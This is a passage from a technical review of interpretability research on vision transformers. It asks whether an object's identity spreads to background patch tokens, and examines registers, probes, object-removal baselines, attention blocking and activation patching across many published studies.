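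The results for ordinary tokens complicate the claim that identity reaches every patch. Many of the ordinary tokens in the aircraft photographs must lie on the aircraft, yet a single one gave only 17.1% accuracy. A typical token is therefore not enough for fine distinctions like those between aircraft, whether it is on the object or off it. On ImageNet, by contrast, an ordinary token gave 65.8%, only 3.2 points less than a high-norm one, and the calculation used for Ghiasi and colleagues' model gives a background accuracy of roughly 46% to 57%. DINOv2 may spread information about broad categories across many tokens and keep information about fine ones in a few. Alternatively, broad categories may be easier to guess from whatever a patch shows. It is unclear why the high-norm tokens fell so far short of the CLS token on ImageNet but almost matched it on most other datasets.

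### What a few tokens do to a background average

A background baseline that samples tokens at random will include some high-norm ones. If they make up a share s of the background tokens, background accuracy is

B = (1 − s)Bₒ + sBₕ

where Bₒ is the accuracy on ordinary background tokens and Bₕ the accuracy on high-norm ones. Take the aircraft figures and assume that ordinary background tokens do as well as ordinary tokens in general. With s at 2.37%, the average rises from 17.1% to 18.6%. If the aircraft fills half the image and all the high-norm tokens lie outside it, s doubles and the average reaches 20.0%. A control that takes its distant tokens from the worst border positions, where s is above 20%, would report about 29.5%, although four in five of its tokens had stayed at 17.1%.

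Averaging the background vectors before probing can make the effect larger. Darcet and colleagues report that these tokens have roughly ten times the norm of the others, so 2.37% of the tokens contribute about a fifth of the summed norm of the vectors being averaged. A probe that learns how to weight patches could also pick out a single high-norm token and ignore the rest of the background. Whether a control should exclude these tokens depends on what it is meant to test, which a later section discusses.

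Darcet and colleagues sorted tokens by norm and used no object masks, so they did not compare objects with background. Their ordinary tokens include both object and background, and their high-norm tokens lie mostly, but not always, on background. The difference between 17.1% and 79.1% is therefore not a locality gap, but it shows that an experiment could find a negative one, where the object is easier to identify from some background tokens than from its own.

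### Registers and larger models

To get rid of the high-norm patch tokens, Darcet and colleagues retrained the model with a few register tokens added to the input. Registers have learned starting values and no place in the image, and they give the model somewhere else to store global information. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared. On the aircraft photographs, a model without registers scored 73.3% from a high-norm token and 15.5% from an ordinary one. With one register, the model scored 71.1% from the register and 14.5% from an ordinary patch token. The global information had moved into the register, and the ordinary patches held about as much of it as before.

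Later work has revised the account of which models have high-norm tokens. *Registers in Small Vision Transformers* reports them in a Small version of DeiT-III, a supervised classifier, so a researcher cannot assume that a small model lacks them. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the study on four families of models and confirmed several of its claims but found that others do not hold for every model. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high norms in models including CLIP and DINOv2 to a sparse set of neurons.

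The training objective also seems to matter. Darcet and colleagues found no high-norm tokens in a masked autoencoder, a model that learns by reconstructing hidden patches of the image. They suggest this is because its loss applies to each patch separately and never requires a summary of the whole image. This supports the idea that image-level objectives cause broadcast, but such objectives can't be the full explanation, because the original DINO also has one and they found no high-norm tokens there.

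*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) puts more weight on the training objective. It describes "lazy aggregation", in which a model uses irrelevant background patches as a shortcut for representing the whole image. The paper attributes this to attention that can reach any patch and labels too coarse to indicate which patches matter. Darcet and colleagues argue that a large model recycles tokens because it needs storage, which registers supply. If training instead rewards the use of background tokens as a shortcut, adding registers would not remove that reward.

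Lappe and Giese studied where the CLS token gets its information in DINOv2 models with registers. In the last layer, they blocked attention to either the registers or the patches and compared the resulting CLS output with the normal output. In the Small and Base models, the output from patches alone arranged the test images almost exactly as the normal output did. The match weakened as models grew, and in the giant model, with about 1.1 billion parameters, the registers reproduced the normal output better than the patches did. In the giant model without registers, the final CLS output came mostly from the CLS token's own state in the previous layer, so the patches contributed little in the last layer.

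In the smaller models, the patches jointly hold the global answer, as the broadcast view predicts, though this doesn't mean that each patch holds it. In the giant model, the answer has formed before the last layer and sits in a few tokens, so copies in every patch are less necessary. Lappe and Giese also trained a classifier on the full CLS output and tested it on the output from patches alone. It did poorly in the two larger models, and they conclude that the CLS token does not take its category information from the patches. But the patches may still contain category information that the CLS token doesn't use, and a classifier fitted to one kind of vector can fail on another that encodes the same category differently.

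Lappe and Giese also settled a dispute by showing that high-norm tokens carry some information about the image. Other researchers had argued that they carry none, because these tokens are nearly identical across images. Lappe and Giese found that registers are also nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, but a few very large components shared by all images dominate that figure. The model shrinks these components before each attention step, and the smaller ones that remain vary with the image.

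### Changing the training to spread the category

Most of this evidence comes from comparing models that differ in several ways at once. Yamada (2026), in *SiamJEPA*, changed one part of the training and measured what could then be read from a single patch token. SiamJEPA is a self-supervised method in which a student network sees part of an image and predicts the vectors that a teacher network computes for hidden patches. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student. The student processes two different sets of visible patches, and an extra loss term, the consistency term, encourages its summaries of the two sets to agree.

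In the variant considered here, training shuffles the teacher's patch tokens before comparing them with the student's predictions, so the student has no information about which patch a target came from. Under a squared-error loss, the best prediction for a randomly drawn token is the average of all the tokens it could be. Shuffling therefore favours predictions that describe the whole image over those that include detail specific to one place.

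Yamada passed complete images through Base-size models trained on ImageNet and applied a linear probe for the ImageNet category to one randomly chosen final patch token. All numbers in the table are percentages correct. The last column comes from a separate probe that predicted which of the 196 grid positions a token came from, where chance is 0.5%.

| Training | One random patch token | Average of all 196 tokens | Position of a token |
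|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled teacher | 54.2 | 71.1 | 18.6 |
| Unshuffled teacher | 30.0 | 65.2 | 93.5 |
| Shuffled, then unshuffled | 22.9 | 73.3 | 75.5 |
| Unshuffled, weak consistency term | 1.8 | 68.3 | not reported |

With the other settings unchanged, shuffling raised single-token accuracy by 24 points and removed most of the position information. Training can therefore control how far the category spreads. The table also shows that a good overall representation does not require broadcast. The model with the best averaged accuracy had less category information in its single tokens than the plain unshuffled model, and the model with a weak consistency term reached 68.3% when its tokens were averaged, although they were almost useless to the probe individually.

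The absolute numbers are less reliable than the ranking, because Yamada trained the probe on averages of 196 tokens and then tested it on single tokens. Each token can be written as hᵢ = g + eᵢ, where g is the average over the image and eᵢ is the part specific to that token. The eᵢ cancel in the average, so a probe W trained on averages is trained only on g. On a single token it computes Wg + Weᵢ, and it was never trained to ignore the eᵢ term. If eᵢ mostly encodes position, as Yamada suspects for the model that scored 1.8%, a probe trained on single tokens might learn to discount it and do far better. These figures are therefore best treated as lower limits on what single tokens contain, and each comes from one training run.

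Raghu and colleagues' CLS model shows that the mismatch isn't the only reason for such a gap. A probe on the average of the patch tokens performed about as well as one on the CLS token until the last few layers, while probes on single tokens did very poorly even though they were trained on single tokens. The probes had only ten training examples per category, so this doesn't prove that the tokens lacked information about the category. Still, averaging over the background and sampling one background token can give very different baselines for the same model.

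### One label per image

The main weakness of the evidence for broadcast is that nearly all of it comes from images with a single label, where the object's identity and the image's label are the same. A probe can read "airliner" from a background token whether the token encodes the category of the whole image or the presence of an airliner elsewhere in it, so the probe's success doesn't show that the token carries information about an object.

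Darcet and colleagues' results suggest that high-norm tokens hold something closer to a description of the whole picture. These tokens also outperform ordinary ones when the labels don't name objects. On SUN, whose labels name scenes, accuracy was 78.5% for high-norm tokens and 37.7% for ordinary ones, and on a texture dataset it was 84.9% and 63.1%. A summary of the whole image would support all of these predictions, and would also reveal an object's identity whenever that object dominates the picture.

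*Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (Drexlin, Hense and Dippel, 2026) shows more clearly what such a summary leaves out. They trained a network to reconstruct images from DINOv2's tokens. Given only the four registers, the network recovered some of the colour and texture but lost much of the detail of objects and their arrangement. In a separate test, they predicted an image's average colour from its averaged patch tokens, and adding the registers raised the share of variance explained from 0.735 to 0.820. A register can still hold category information, since Darcet and colleagues identified aircraft models from one 71.1% of the time. A token can therefore hold global information, and even the right category, without representing the object in any detail.

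Scene cues may also help a probe predict the label of a single-label image. None of these experiments hid the object before encoding the image, so some of the accuracy from corner tokens and random tokens may come from what the background itself shows. Scene cues don't easily explain the high accuracy of high-norm tokens on aircraft models, but they are a more plausible explanation for the ImageNet results, because many ImageNet categories have typical surroundings.

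Images with several objects would help test whether background patches carry only the image's dominant label or the identity of every object. For example, one could probe a patch of bare wall in a photograph of a dog beside a handbag, where "dog" is the dominant label and dogs do not predict handbags in the dataset. If training has spread only the dominant label, the probe should detect the dog but perform near chance on the handbag. It should detect both if attention distributes the identity of every object.

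## The view that background patches decode the scene, and how to test it

On the third view, a probe usually predicts "cow" from a background token because the token encodes pasture, without receiving any information from the cow's patches. The probe should then predict "cow" about as often when the same field has no cow in it.

A background token can use scene information from other patches as well as its own. Attention can bring in information about a fence on one side of the image and a barn on the other, so by the later layers a token on plain grass may describe a farm fairly well. A rise in background accuracy from the first layer to the last could come from this scene information, so it isn't enough to establish broadcast. A researcher also has to change the information the object could have contributed.

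### How much a background gives away

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured scene cues in whole images. They grouped ImageNet categories into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, with 5,045 training and 450 test images in each. They made seven altered versions of the set, three that hide the object and four that keep it but change its surroundings. They located the object using its annotated bounding box or GrabCut, an algorithm that traces its outline.

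They trained a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on each version and tested it on all of them. The table gives the percentage correct, and chance is 11.1%.

| What the test images show | Network trained on unaltered images | Network trained on the same kind of image |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| Background, black rectangle over the object | 32.9 | 54.3 |
| Background, rectangle filled with tiled background | 40.5 | 50.3 |
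| Background, black silhouette of the object | 42.2 | 70.9 |
| Object on black | 63.2 | 84.2 |
| Object on a background from its own class | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| Object on a background from a random class | 53.6 | 71.5 |
| Object on a background from the next class in the list | 48.8 | 78.1 |

A network trained on unaltered photographs classified 40.5% of the tiled backgrounds correctly. The network trained on tiled backgrounds classified 49.1% of the unaltered photographs correctly, although its training images had the objects removed.

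The pasted sets with same-class and random-class backgrounds contain the same kinds of cut edges, so the 20-point difference between them measures the effect of the background's class. This gap was 13 to 22 points in five networks trained on a larger nine-class set and 6 to 14 points in five trained on all of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer labels nor more images fully explained the smaller gaps. An estimate of the background cue from one model is therefore a poor substitute for measuring it in another.

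Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, repeated the background-only test with newer models and a harder task. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and asked the models to choose among a thousand categories. Six representative models averaged 13.3% correct, where chance is 0.1%. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 categories most similar to the right one, by a measure based on classifier weights, compared with 2.5% expected from uniform guessing. Backgrounds can therefore help a probe with broad labels even when they suggest the wrong species of bird, because the probe only has to answer "bird".

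All these classifiers saw the complete background, and a single patch shows much less. But a late-layer token may contain cues from every other background patch, so the whole-image results are a reasonable indication of what it could contain.

### Hiding the object before encoding

The most direct test is to hide the object's pixels, run the vision transformer on the edited picture, and probe tokens at the same background positions as before. The resulting accuracy is the object-removed baseline. The scene, label frequencies and token positions stay the same, but attention can no longer copy information from the object. This test requires hiding the object before encoding, whereas the ablation studies described earlier replaced tokens afterwards.

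The main difficulty is removing all of the object and nothing else. A black silhouette hides every pixel of a giraffe but leaves its outline. Results from Xiao and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much an outline reveals. Their network trained on random backgrounds, which had little reason to learn scene cues, scored 15.3% on images with a black rectangle over the object and 26.7% on images with a black silhouette.

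Rectangles leak information too, because their size reflects the size of the object. A network trained on objects against black backgrounds correctly classified about 23% of the background-only images, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the visible size of the box. Hiding a region of the same size and shape in every image would remove this cue, but it would also hide more of the background around small objects.

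Other traces can lie outside the mask, such as a boat's wake and reflection or a dog's lead. The image may also contain a second dog. Xiao and colleagues checked their test images by hand and discarded background-only images that still contained an object of the class. Any such trace raises the object-removed baseline, so information that came from the object is attributed to the scene.

Unnatural input can cause the opposite error. A large black rectangle may disturb how the encoder represents everything around it, which lowers the baseline and makes broadcast look stronger. In the table, the network trained on ordinary photographs lost almost eight points when black rectangles replaced tiled ones, although both hide the same part of the image. One check is to hide an equally large piece of background and leave the object visible. If background accuracy also falls in that test, hiding part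 of the image causes some of the drop regardless of whether the object is hidden.

Inpainting, which fills the hole with plausible scenery from a generative model, gives the most natural images. Xiao and colleagues avoided it because a model that fills a hole in a picture of a flower may add an insect. The new insect carries no information from the original one, since the model's only inputs were the flower and the shape of the hole, but it turns a weak cue into a visible object, which raises the baseline.

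Some inpainting systems can bring back the object they were meant to erase. *CLIPAway* (2024) describes methods that guide the filling with an embedding, a vector computed from the original photograph. The erased object reappeared when the embedding represented the whole image, and still appeared, less prominently, when the embedding focused on the background. Ordinary inpainting also needs supervision. Bersch and colleagues found that automatic removal often left duplicated textures, implausible structures or remnants of the object, so they selected each region by hand, repeated the inpainting where necessary and kept only the backgrounds that passed inspection.

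Before their ablations, Schaumlöffel and colleagues applied an inpainting filter that discarded about two-thirds of their 6,403 objects. This fraction doesn't show how common scene cues are, because the discarded objects include some that a model had failed to recognise in the first place.

### Splitting background accuracy

The object-removed baseline makes it possible to divide background accuracy into two parts. Write C for chance, E for the object-removed baseline and B for background accuracy on the intact images. Then

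B − C = (B − E) + (E − C)

The equation is always true, since E cancels, but its interpretation depends on how well the object was removed. If hiding the object deleted all information about it and did no other damage, E − C estimates what the probe gets from cues, and B − E estimates what the object added. E − C also includes anything the probe gets from token position or unequal label frequencies, unless the researcher has controlled for them.

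In an invented experiment with ten equally common categories, chance is 10%. The probe reaches 82% on object tokens, 61% on background tokens and 34% on the same background positions once the object is removed. Scene cues account for 34 − 10 = 24 points, the object for 61 − 34 = 27, and the locality gap is 82 − 61 = 21. Without the removal step, all 51 points above chance on background tokens might have been mistaken for broadcast, although nearly half of them were available from the scene without the object. These differences also need confidence intervals, which are worked out in a later section.

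The probe for E should be trained on object-removed images. A probe trained on intact images may rely on a signal from the object and ignore a fence that would have predicted the object nearly as well. It would then do badly without the object, and B − E would include the fence's information as if it were broadcast from the object. This effect can be large. Training Xiao and colleagues' networks on tiled backgrounds raised their accuracy on such backgrounds from 40.5% to 50.3%.

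Even with perfect removal, the two parts are not fixed quantities of information. Accuracy counts a correct answer once, however many signals pointed to it. Suppose the scene settles the answer for a fraction c of background tokens and a signal from the object settles it for a fraction b, independently, and that the probe guesses among the ten categories when neither does. Then

E = c + (1 − c)/10

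B = 1 − 0.9(1 − c)(1 − b)

With E at 0.34 and B at 0.61, c is about 0.27 and b about 0.41. The object's signal alone would give an accuracy of 0.41 + 0.59/10, or about 47%, which is 37 points above chance. Subtracting E from B gives only 27 points because it measures what the object adds to the scene, and in many cases the scene already determines the answer.

The object and background can also be sufficient together when neither is sufficient alone. Xiao and colleagues tested a network on each full image, on its object against a random background, and on its background alone. For some images, the network was right only when given the full image. These images, together with those where the background was enough but the object was not, made up about 35% of the test set.

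### Unrelated and balanced backgrounds

Pasting objects onto unrelated backgrounds measures the object's signal without help from the scene. The researcher cuts each object out, places it on a background from a random class, and trains and tests the probe on background tokens from these composites. The scene no longer predicts the label, so accuracy above chance has to come from the object or from traces of the pasting. If P is this accuracy, the departure from simple addition is

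B − E − P + C

In the invented case, with P at 47%, this comes to −10 points. Xiao and colleagues' whole-image results give a real example. The best choice for B is their set of objects pasted on backgrounds of the same class, because both kinds of image then have cut edges. The network trained on unaltered photographs gives 73.8 − 40.5 − 53.6 + 11.1, or about −9 points. A suitable background added 29 points on its own but only 20 when the object was also present.

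However, an unrelated background suggests a different category, so it isn't neutral. The same network scored 53.6% on objects with random backgrounds, while one trained on such images scored 71.5%. A probe trained on ordinary photographs would have the same problem, so it needs retraining on the composites.

Retraining the probe doesn't stop the new scene from interfering inside the encoder. Bersch and colleagues made 953,862 composites from 260 backgrounds and sorted them by how much the pasted object's category differed from the background's original one. In all 35 models, accuracy was lower for the most dissimilar pairs than for the most similar, by 14.5 points on average. Controlling for placement, size and the difficulty of each background and cutout reduced the gap to 9.9 points. Measures of the visible seam around the object, tested on a separate sample, made almost no difference.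 So P probably underestimates how much object information reaches the background in an ordinary photograph.

The composites also provide some of the better evidence for broadcast. Bersch and colleagues applied the output layer of ViT-B/16 to every patch token in 75,000 composites and checked whether each token's predicted category was closer to the pasted object or to the background's original category. The objects covered about 10% of the image on average. When the model classified the image correctly, most tokens that favoured either category favoured the object by the last layer, and in the clearest successes evidence for the object had spread over most of the patch grid. The pixels of an unrelated background can't easily explain these results.

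The "clearest successes" are partly circular as evidence, because Bersch and colleagues defined them as correct answers in which more than three-quarters of the leaning tokens favoured the object. But tokens also shifted towards the object across correct predictions as a whole. When the model was wrong, the tokens stayed evenly divided or leaned towards the background, so the object's identity does not reach every patch in every image.

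Researchers can avoid editing images by selecting photographs so that every category appears equally often in every kind of scene, much as Khajuria and colleagues balanced their pairs of objects. If the same share of cows and horses stand on pasture, pasture no longer helps a probe tell them apart. This works even when the frozen encoder was trained on unbalanced data, because the probe gains nothing from a cue that doesn't predict the label in the probe's data.

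Balancing only covers cues that somebody has labelled, so it may miss, for example, a difference between the fences in cow and horse pastures. There may also be too few photographs of cows on beaches to balance that scene. The object-removed baseline is a useful check because E should fall to chance if the balancing has worked and the removal leaves no trace.

### Cutting attention between regions

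Another approach leaves the image unchanged but prevents background tokens from attending to object tokens at every layer, so that their attention weights sum to one over the remaining tokens. The CLS token and any registers must also be prevented from attending to object tokens, since they could otherwise carry object information from one layer to the background tokens in the next.

With all these routes closed, the background tokens are the same as if the researcher had deleted the object's patches from the input. This gives an object-removed baseline without a black rectangle or inpainting, but it has two of the same problems. The silhouette can still leak, because the position embeddings of the remaining tokens reveal which places are empty, and most encoders were never trained on such incomplete images.

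The block also has to be in the vision transformer. Schaumlöffel and colleagues worked inside the language model, where they stopped the tokens that follow the image from attending to the object's tokens. That helps to find the layers where the language model uses the object's tokens, but it can't separate scene cues from broadcast in the encoder's background tokens.

In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) blocked the encoder's attention between parts of a single object to test whether tokens on a bird's head, for example, also encode its wings. Their data include CUB (11,788 photographs of birds) and CelebA (202,599 photographs of faces). Both have labels for attributes of particular parts, such as wing colour or whether the person is smiling.

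An automatic method divided each bird or face into parts. For each part, Aniraj and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict all the attributes from that part's vector. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the probe ranks images that have an attribute above those that lack it. For the attributes of a part g, let K⁺ be the discovered parts that match g and K⁻ the others. Part specificity is

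PS_g = (average mAP over K⁺) − (average mAP over K⁻)

and the overall score is the average over all g. It is a locality gap between parts. If the wing's vector is no better than the head's for predicting wing colour, part specificity for the wing is zero.

A low score may mean that information has leaked between parts, or only that the parts resemble each other, since a bird with a black head often has black wings. To separate these explanations, Aniraj and colleagues computed the vectors in two ways. In late masking, the encoder processes the whole image, and the part's vector is the average of its final patch tokens. In early masking, each part gets its own copy of the CLS token, which can attend only to that part's patches at every layer. Early masking rules out leakage, so anything that can still be predicted from the wrong part must come from real correlations or from what that part's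 own pixels show.

| Encoder | CUB, late masking | CUB, early masking | CelebA, late masking | CelebA, early masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINOv1 | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

DINOv3's late-masking score was about a quarter of its early-masking score on birds and about a seventh on faces. Early-masking scores are much lower for birds than for faces. Aniraj and colleagues attribute this to stronger correlations between bird attributes, since the colours of a bird's head and wings tend to go together more than a hat and a smile do.

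Late masking uses averaged patch tokens and early masking uses a CLS token, so part of the difference between them might come from the kind of token. The masked autoencoder's small improvement on birds, from 0.033 to 0.040, could mean that little information leaks between its patches, or that its CLS token is a poor summary. Averaging the patch tokens under both kinds of masking would settle this. The differences on faces are so large that the choice of token seems unlikely to explain them alone.

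Isolating the parts also lowers performance, and the size of the drop shows how useful the information from other parts was. Aniraj and colleagues built a two-stage model, in which a first encoder finds the parts and a second processes each of them separately. Predicting only from the isolated parts gave an mAP of 63.5% on faces, compared with 72.0% for a single-stage model. On birds the difference was half a point (34.2% against 34.7%). So a bird's parts can encode a lot about each other even when that information adds little to predictions of their attributes.

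Aniraj and colleagues also ran a test on chest X-rays. For each medical finding, they checked whether the image part that predicted it most strongly overlapped the area that radiologists had marked. With RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays, the two overlapped 53% of the time with late masking and 62% with early masking. In the other 38% of cases with early masking, the strongest prediction came from a part that was entirely outside the marked area and had received no information from it. Aniraj and colleagues mention chest drains as the kind of correlated object that a model may use in place of diseased tissue. Like a pasture, a drain is a cue that remains in the image when attention is blocked.

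### Models with limited communication between patches

The tests so far take a finished encoder and change its input or its attention. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, limited communication during training, so that a model never learns to depend on messages it will not receive. The starting point was ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with 12 layers and three attention heads in each. Every head's output passes through a narrow, noisy channel before it reaches the patch token, and training adds a charge for using the channel:

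loss = classification loss + β × (total information sent)

The information term is an upper bound, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A large β penalizes communication heavily. Removing attention altogether makes each patch token depend only on its own pixels and position, so broadcast is impossible. Any background accuracy above chance would then have to come from the patch itself, or from position and label frequencies.

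On a hundred ImageNet categories, the model without attention classified 69.2% of images correctly by averaging its patches, and the unmodified transformer classified 78.2% correctly. Allowing about one nat of communication for every ten patches raised accuracy by one or two percentage points, and allowing about one nat per patch raised it by roughly two more. Much of this task therefore requires no communication between patches, which makes the scene-cue view more plausible for single-label photographs. However, the 69.2% figure is not a baseline with the object removed, because the average included the object's own patches.

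The predictions of individual patches support the opposite conclusion. Without attention, the patches of one image often predicted the equivalent of more than 50 different categories, and their predictions converged as communication between patches became easier. A typical patch is thus a poor guide to the category until it receives information from the others. If a probe can read the right category from almost any token of an ordinary model with average pooling, local cues are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

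The first messages to appear seem to mark similar patches rather than identify the object. At the highest communication cost that Murphy analysed in detail, only one head remained active, and it seemed to mark patches that resembled others in the same image. Murphy tested this by copying a patch to 4, 16 or 64 other places, and the head's signal moved further in the same direction as the number of copies grew. Communication can therefore improve classification by giving a grass patch information about grass elsewhere in the image, before the patch receives any information about a cow.

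Murphy did not compare object tokens with background tokens. Training probes on the background tokens of these models would show how background accuracy grows as communication between patches is penalized less, without hiding or pasting anything. But each value of β produces a separately trained model, and a model that cannot share information between patches may learn to extract more from a patch of grass than an ordinary transformer would. Its background accuracy could then overstate how much the ordinary transformer gets from local cues, so the ordinary transformer would still need the object-removed baseline.

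## The view that decoding accuracy cannot show where identity is used

A sceptic can accept every control described so far and still doubt that decoding accuracy shows where the model uses identity. Suppose a probe decodes "dog" from the token for a patch of grass, and its accuracy drops to chance when a researcher hides the dog before encoding the image. The information in the grass token then came from the dog, but this doesn't show that the model uses it there. The researcher trained the probe to find whatever separates the categories, and the model's later layers may not use that information. The same doubt applies to the token for a patch on the dog itself.

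Information is decodable from a token if a probe can recover it. The model uses the information there if changing it in that token would change the model's output. In the last layer of a model that classifies from the CLS token, information can be decodable from the patch tokens even though the model doesn't use it there. Ghiasi and colleagues could identify the ImageNet category from a single final patch token about 76% of the time, but replacing all the final patch tokens with noise would not have changed any of the model's answers.

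### Activation patching in a counting model

In earlier layers, a researcher has to test for use by experiment. Activation patching starts with two images that should get different answers, a source and a target. The researcher runs the model on both, then runs the target again and replaces the vector of token i at one layer with the vector from the source:

h_target,i ← h_source,i

The later layers continue from the altered state. If the output moves towards the source's answer, the model used something in the transplanted vector. This test is more specific than the ablations in vision-language models, which removed a token's content without replacing it with a particular alternative.

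Huang and Chang combined this method with their probes on object, background and CLS tokens. They used 100 images for each count and held out a quarter for testing. Their model, a 12-layer ViT-B/32, counted perfectly on both the training and test images. Their main example pairs an image of a one-patch square and a three-patch rectangle with an image of the square alone. They patched one layer at a time and tracked the model's preference for "2" over "1".

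| Transplanted tokens | Source image | Target image | Change in the answer | Where the change occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | Two objects | One object | 1 to 2 | Early layers |
| Empty patches in the rectangle's place | One object | Two objects | 2 to 1 | Early layers |
| Square | Two objects | One object | 1 to 2 | Middle layers |
| Square | One object | Two objects | 2 to 1 | Middle layers |
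| CLS token | Two objects | One object | 1 to 2 | Final layers |
| CLS token | One object | Two objects | 2 to 1 | Final layers |

The early-layer results are unsurprising. A token there mostly describes its own pixels, so transplanting the rectangle amounts to adding an object. The results for the square are more surprising, because the answer follows the source image even though both images contain the same square in the same place. By the middle layers, the square's token must contain information about the rest of the image, and the model uses it.

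Probe accuracy did not match the patching results. In the middle layers, where patching the square changed the answer, probes on object tokens were still inaccurate. Probes on the CLS token had already passed 90% there, although patching that token had no effect. In the final layers, probes could decode the count from both object and background tokens, but patching the object tokens no longer changed the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still moving information from the object tokens to the CLS token in the middle layers, and that the CLS token determines the answer at the end. They describe this explanation as preliminary.

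Larger counts gave a similar but messier result. With four objects in the source image and only the rectangle in the target, transplanting the rectangle's tokens raised the answer from 1 to 2 at layers 6 to 8 (counting from 0) and had no effect at layers 9 to 11. Adding one square's token raised it to 3 at layers 6 and 7, but no combination Huang and Chang tried restored the full count of 4. So the middle-layer tokens shift the answer towards the source image's count without containing an exact count. Huang and Chang saw the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images.

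The architecture explains part of the mismatch, because an object token cannot affect the answer when a patch replaces the output of the last layer, whatever the token contains. The effect had already disappeared in the two layers before that, which is more informative. The weak decoding in the middle layers may also be partly due to the probes. With one token per image, each probe had about 750 training vectors of 768 numbers each, and more data might have allowed the probes to detect a count that they missed.

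A count is a property of the whole image, so high background accuracy is expected here and is weak evidence about where a model represents identity. The images are also synthetic, and all the results come from one trained model. The results do show that ranking tokens and layers by probe accuracy can give a quite different order from ranking them by their effect on the output.

A patch that has no effect is harder to interpret than one that does, because if most of the grid contains the count, replacing one or three tokens leaves many copies for later layers to use. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that patching only the last token, as is common in language models, did not work in vision-language models because visual information was spread over many image tokens. Patching the full sequence gave very different results. To test whether a model uses a broadcast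 signal, a researcher therefore needs to patch the whole background at once.

### The same mismatch with category labels

*Lab Note*, an informal online write-up, reports a similar mismatch for ImageNet labels in five pretrained vision transformers, including DINOv2 and CLIP. Its author trained probes on the CLS token at each layer, then shuffled the CLS tokens among the 128 images in a batch, one layer at a time. Probe accuracy rose gradually through the layers, but shuffling reduced the models' accuracy only in the last few. It had little effect at any layer in CLIP, because the classifier in that test averaged the patch tokens.

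Shuffling is a stronger test than deletion because it gives the model evidence for a wrong label, which should mislead a model that relies on the CLS token. The shuffling result also fits Ghiasi and colleagues' finding that a model could do without the CLS token until its twelfth layer. If shuffling at some layer doesn't reduce accuracy, the other tokens at that layer must hold enough evidence for the label. Shuffling doesn't show whether that evidence is on the object or the background.

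Small language models allow a cleaner test because researchers can compute exactly what information the model needs. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the latest unclosed opening bracket. A probe partly recovered each position's nesting depth (a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions), but removing the directions the probe used did not lower the model's accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 0.014.

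Even in this case, "unused" was too strong, because when Sharma and colleagues intervened on the attention layer's queries and keys, they found that the same directions helped determine where the model attends. The first test had shown only that removing the information in one particular way had no effect.

Probe accuracy also cannot show where a model uses information if it is near its maximum at every layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe that scored 1.000 at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model, while the largest effect of an intervention was at layer 5. Similarly, if object and background accuracy are both near 100%, the difference between them does not show where the model uses the object's identity.

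### Reading tokens with the model's own head

One response to the sceptic is to replace the trained probe with the classifier's own output layer, or head, as Ghiasi and colleagues did. The head has a weight vector w_c for each category c, and fixed-head decoding scores a patch token h as w_c·h. Because the head is part of the model, these scores seem closer than a trained probe's to what the model would compute from the token.

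Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, used this method to compare object tokens with background tokens. They argue that a trained probe may not find the features that matter for the model's classification. In the last layer of a ViT-B/32, the head gave its highest score to the correct ImageNet category for 71.9% of object tokens and 56.2% of background tokens, a locality gap of about 16 points.

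They also deleted the object's patches from the input, which gives an object-removed baseline. The rate for background tokens fell from 56.2% to 38.7%, where chance is about 0.1%. By the earlier decomposition, 17.5 points depended on the object's patches, and the other 38.6 points above chance came from the scene or from the outline that the missing patches left. Deleting the background instead lowered the rate for object tokens from 71.9% to 44.7%, so under this read-out the rate for each region depended partly on the other region's patches.

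Schaffer and colleagues exposed a serious weakness in the method by comparing the correct category's mean score on the object (S_obj) with its mean score on the background (S_bg) across dozens of models. CLIP has no category head, so they scored each of its tokens by its similarity to the text "a photo of a" followed by the category name. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Images in which the object scored higher |
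|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% |
| DINOv2-L/14 with registers | 41.1% |
| ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation | 6.4% |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% |

All six classifiers in the table identified between 90% and 96% of the images correctly, so poor classification doesn't explain the low scores. DeiT-B/16 and DeiT-S/16 differ mainly in size, yet they fall at opposite ends of the table. Shrinking the network seems unlikely to have moved the object's identity into the background. Vector length doesn't explain the reversal either, since four of the inverted classifiers stayed inverted when Schaffer and colleagues compared only the directions of the vectors.

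### Why a low score does not mean missing information

Comparing S_obj with S_bg means comparing one category's score at two places, while a classifier compares the scores of several categories at one place. For example, a token on a dog might score 5 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", while a token on the grass scores 6 for "dog" and 5.5 for "cat". The grass token has the higher "dog" score, but it separates the two categories by only half a point, compared with four points for the dog token.

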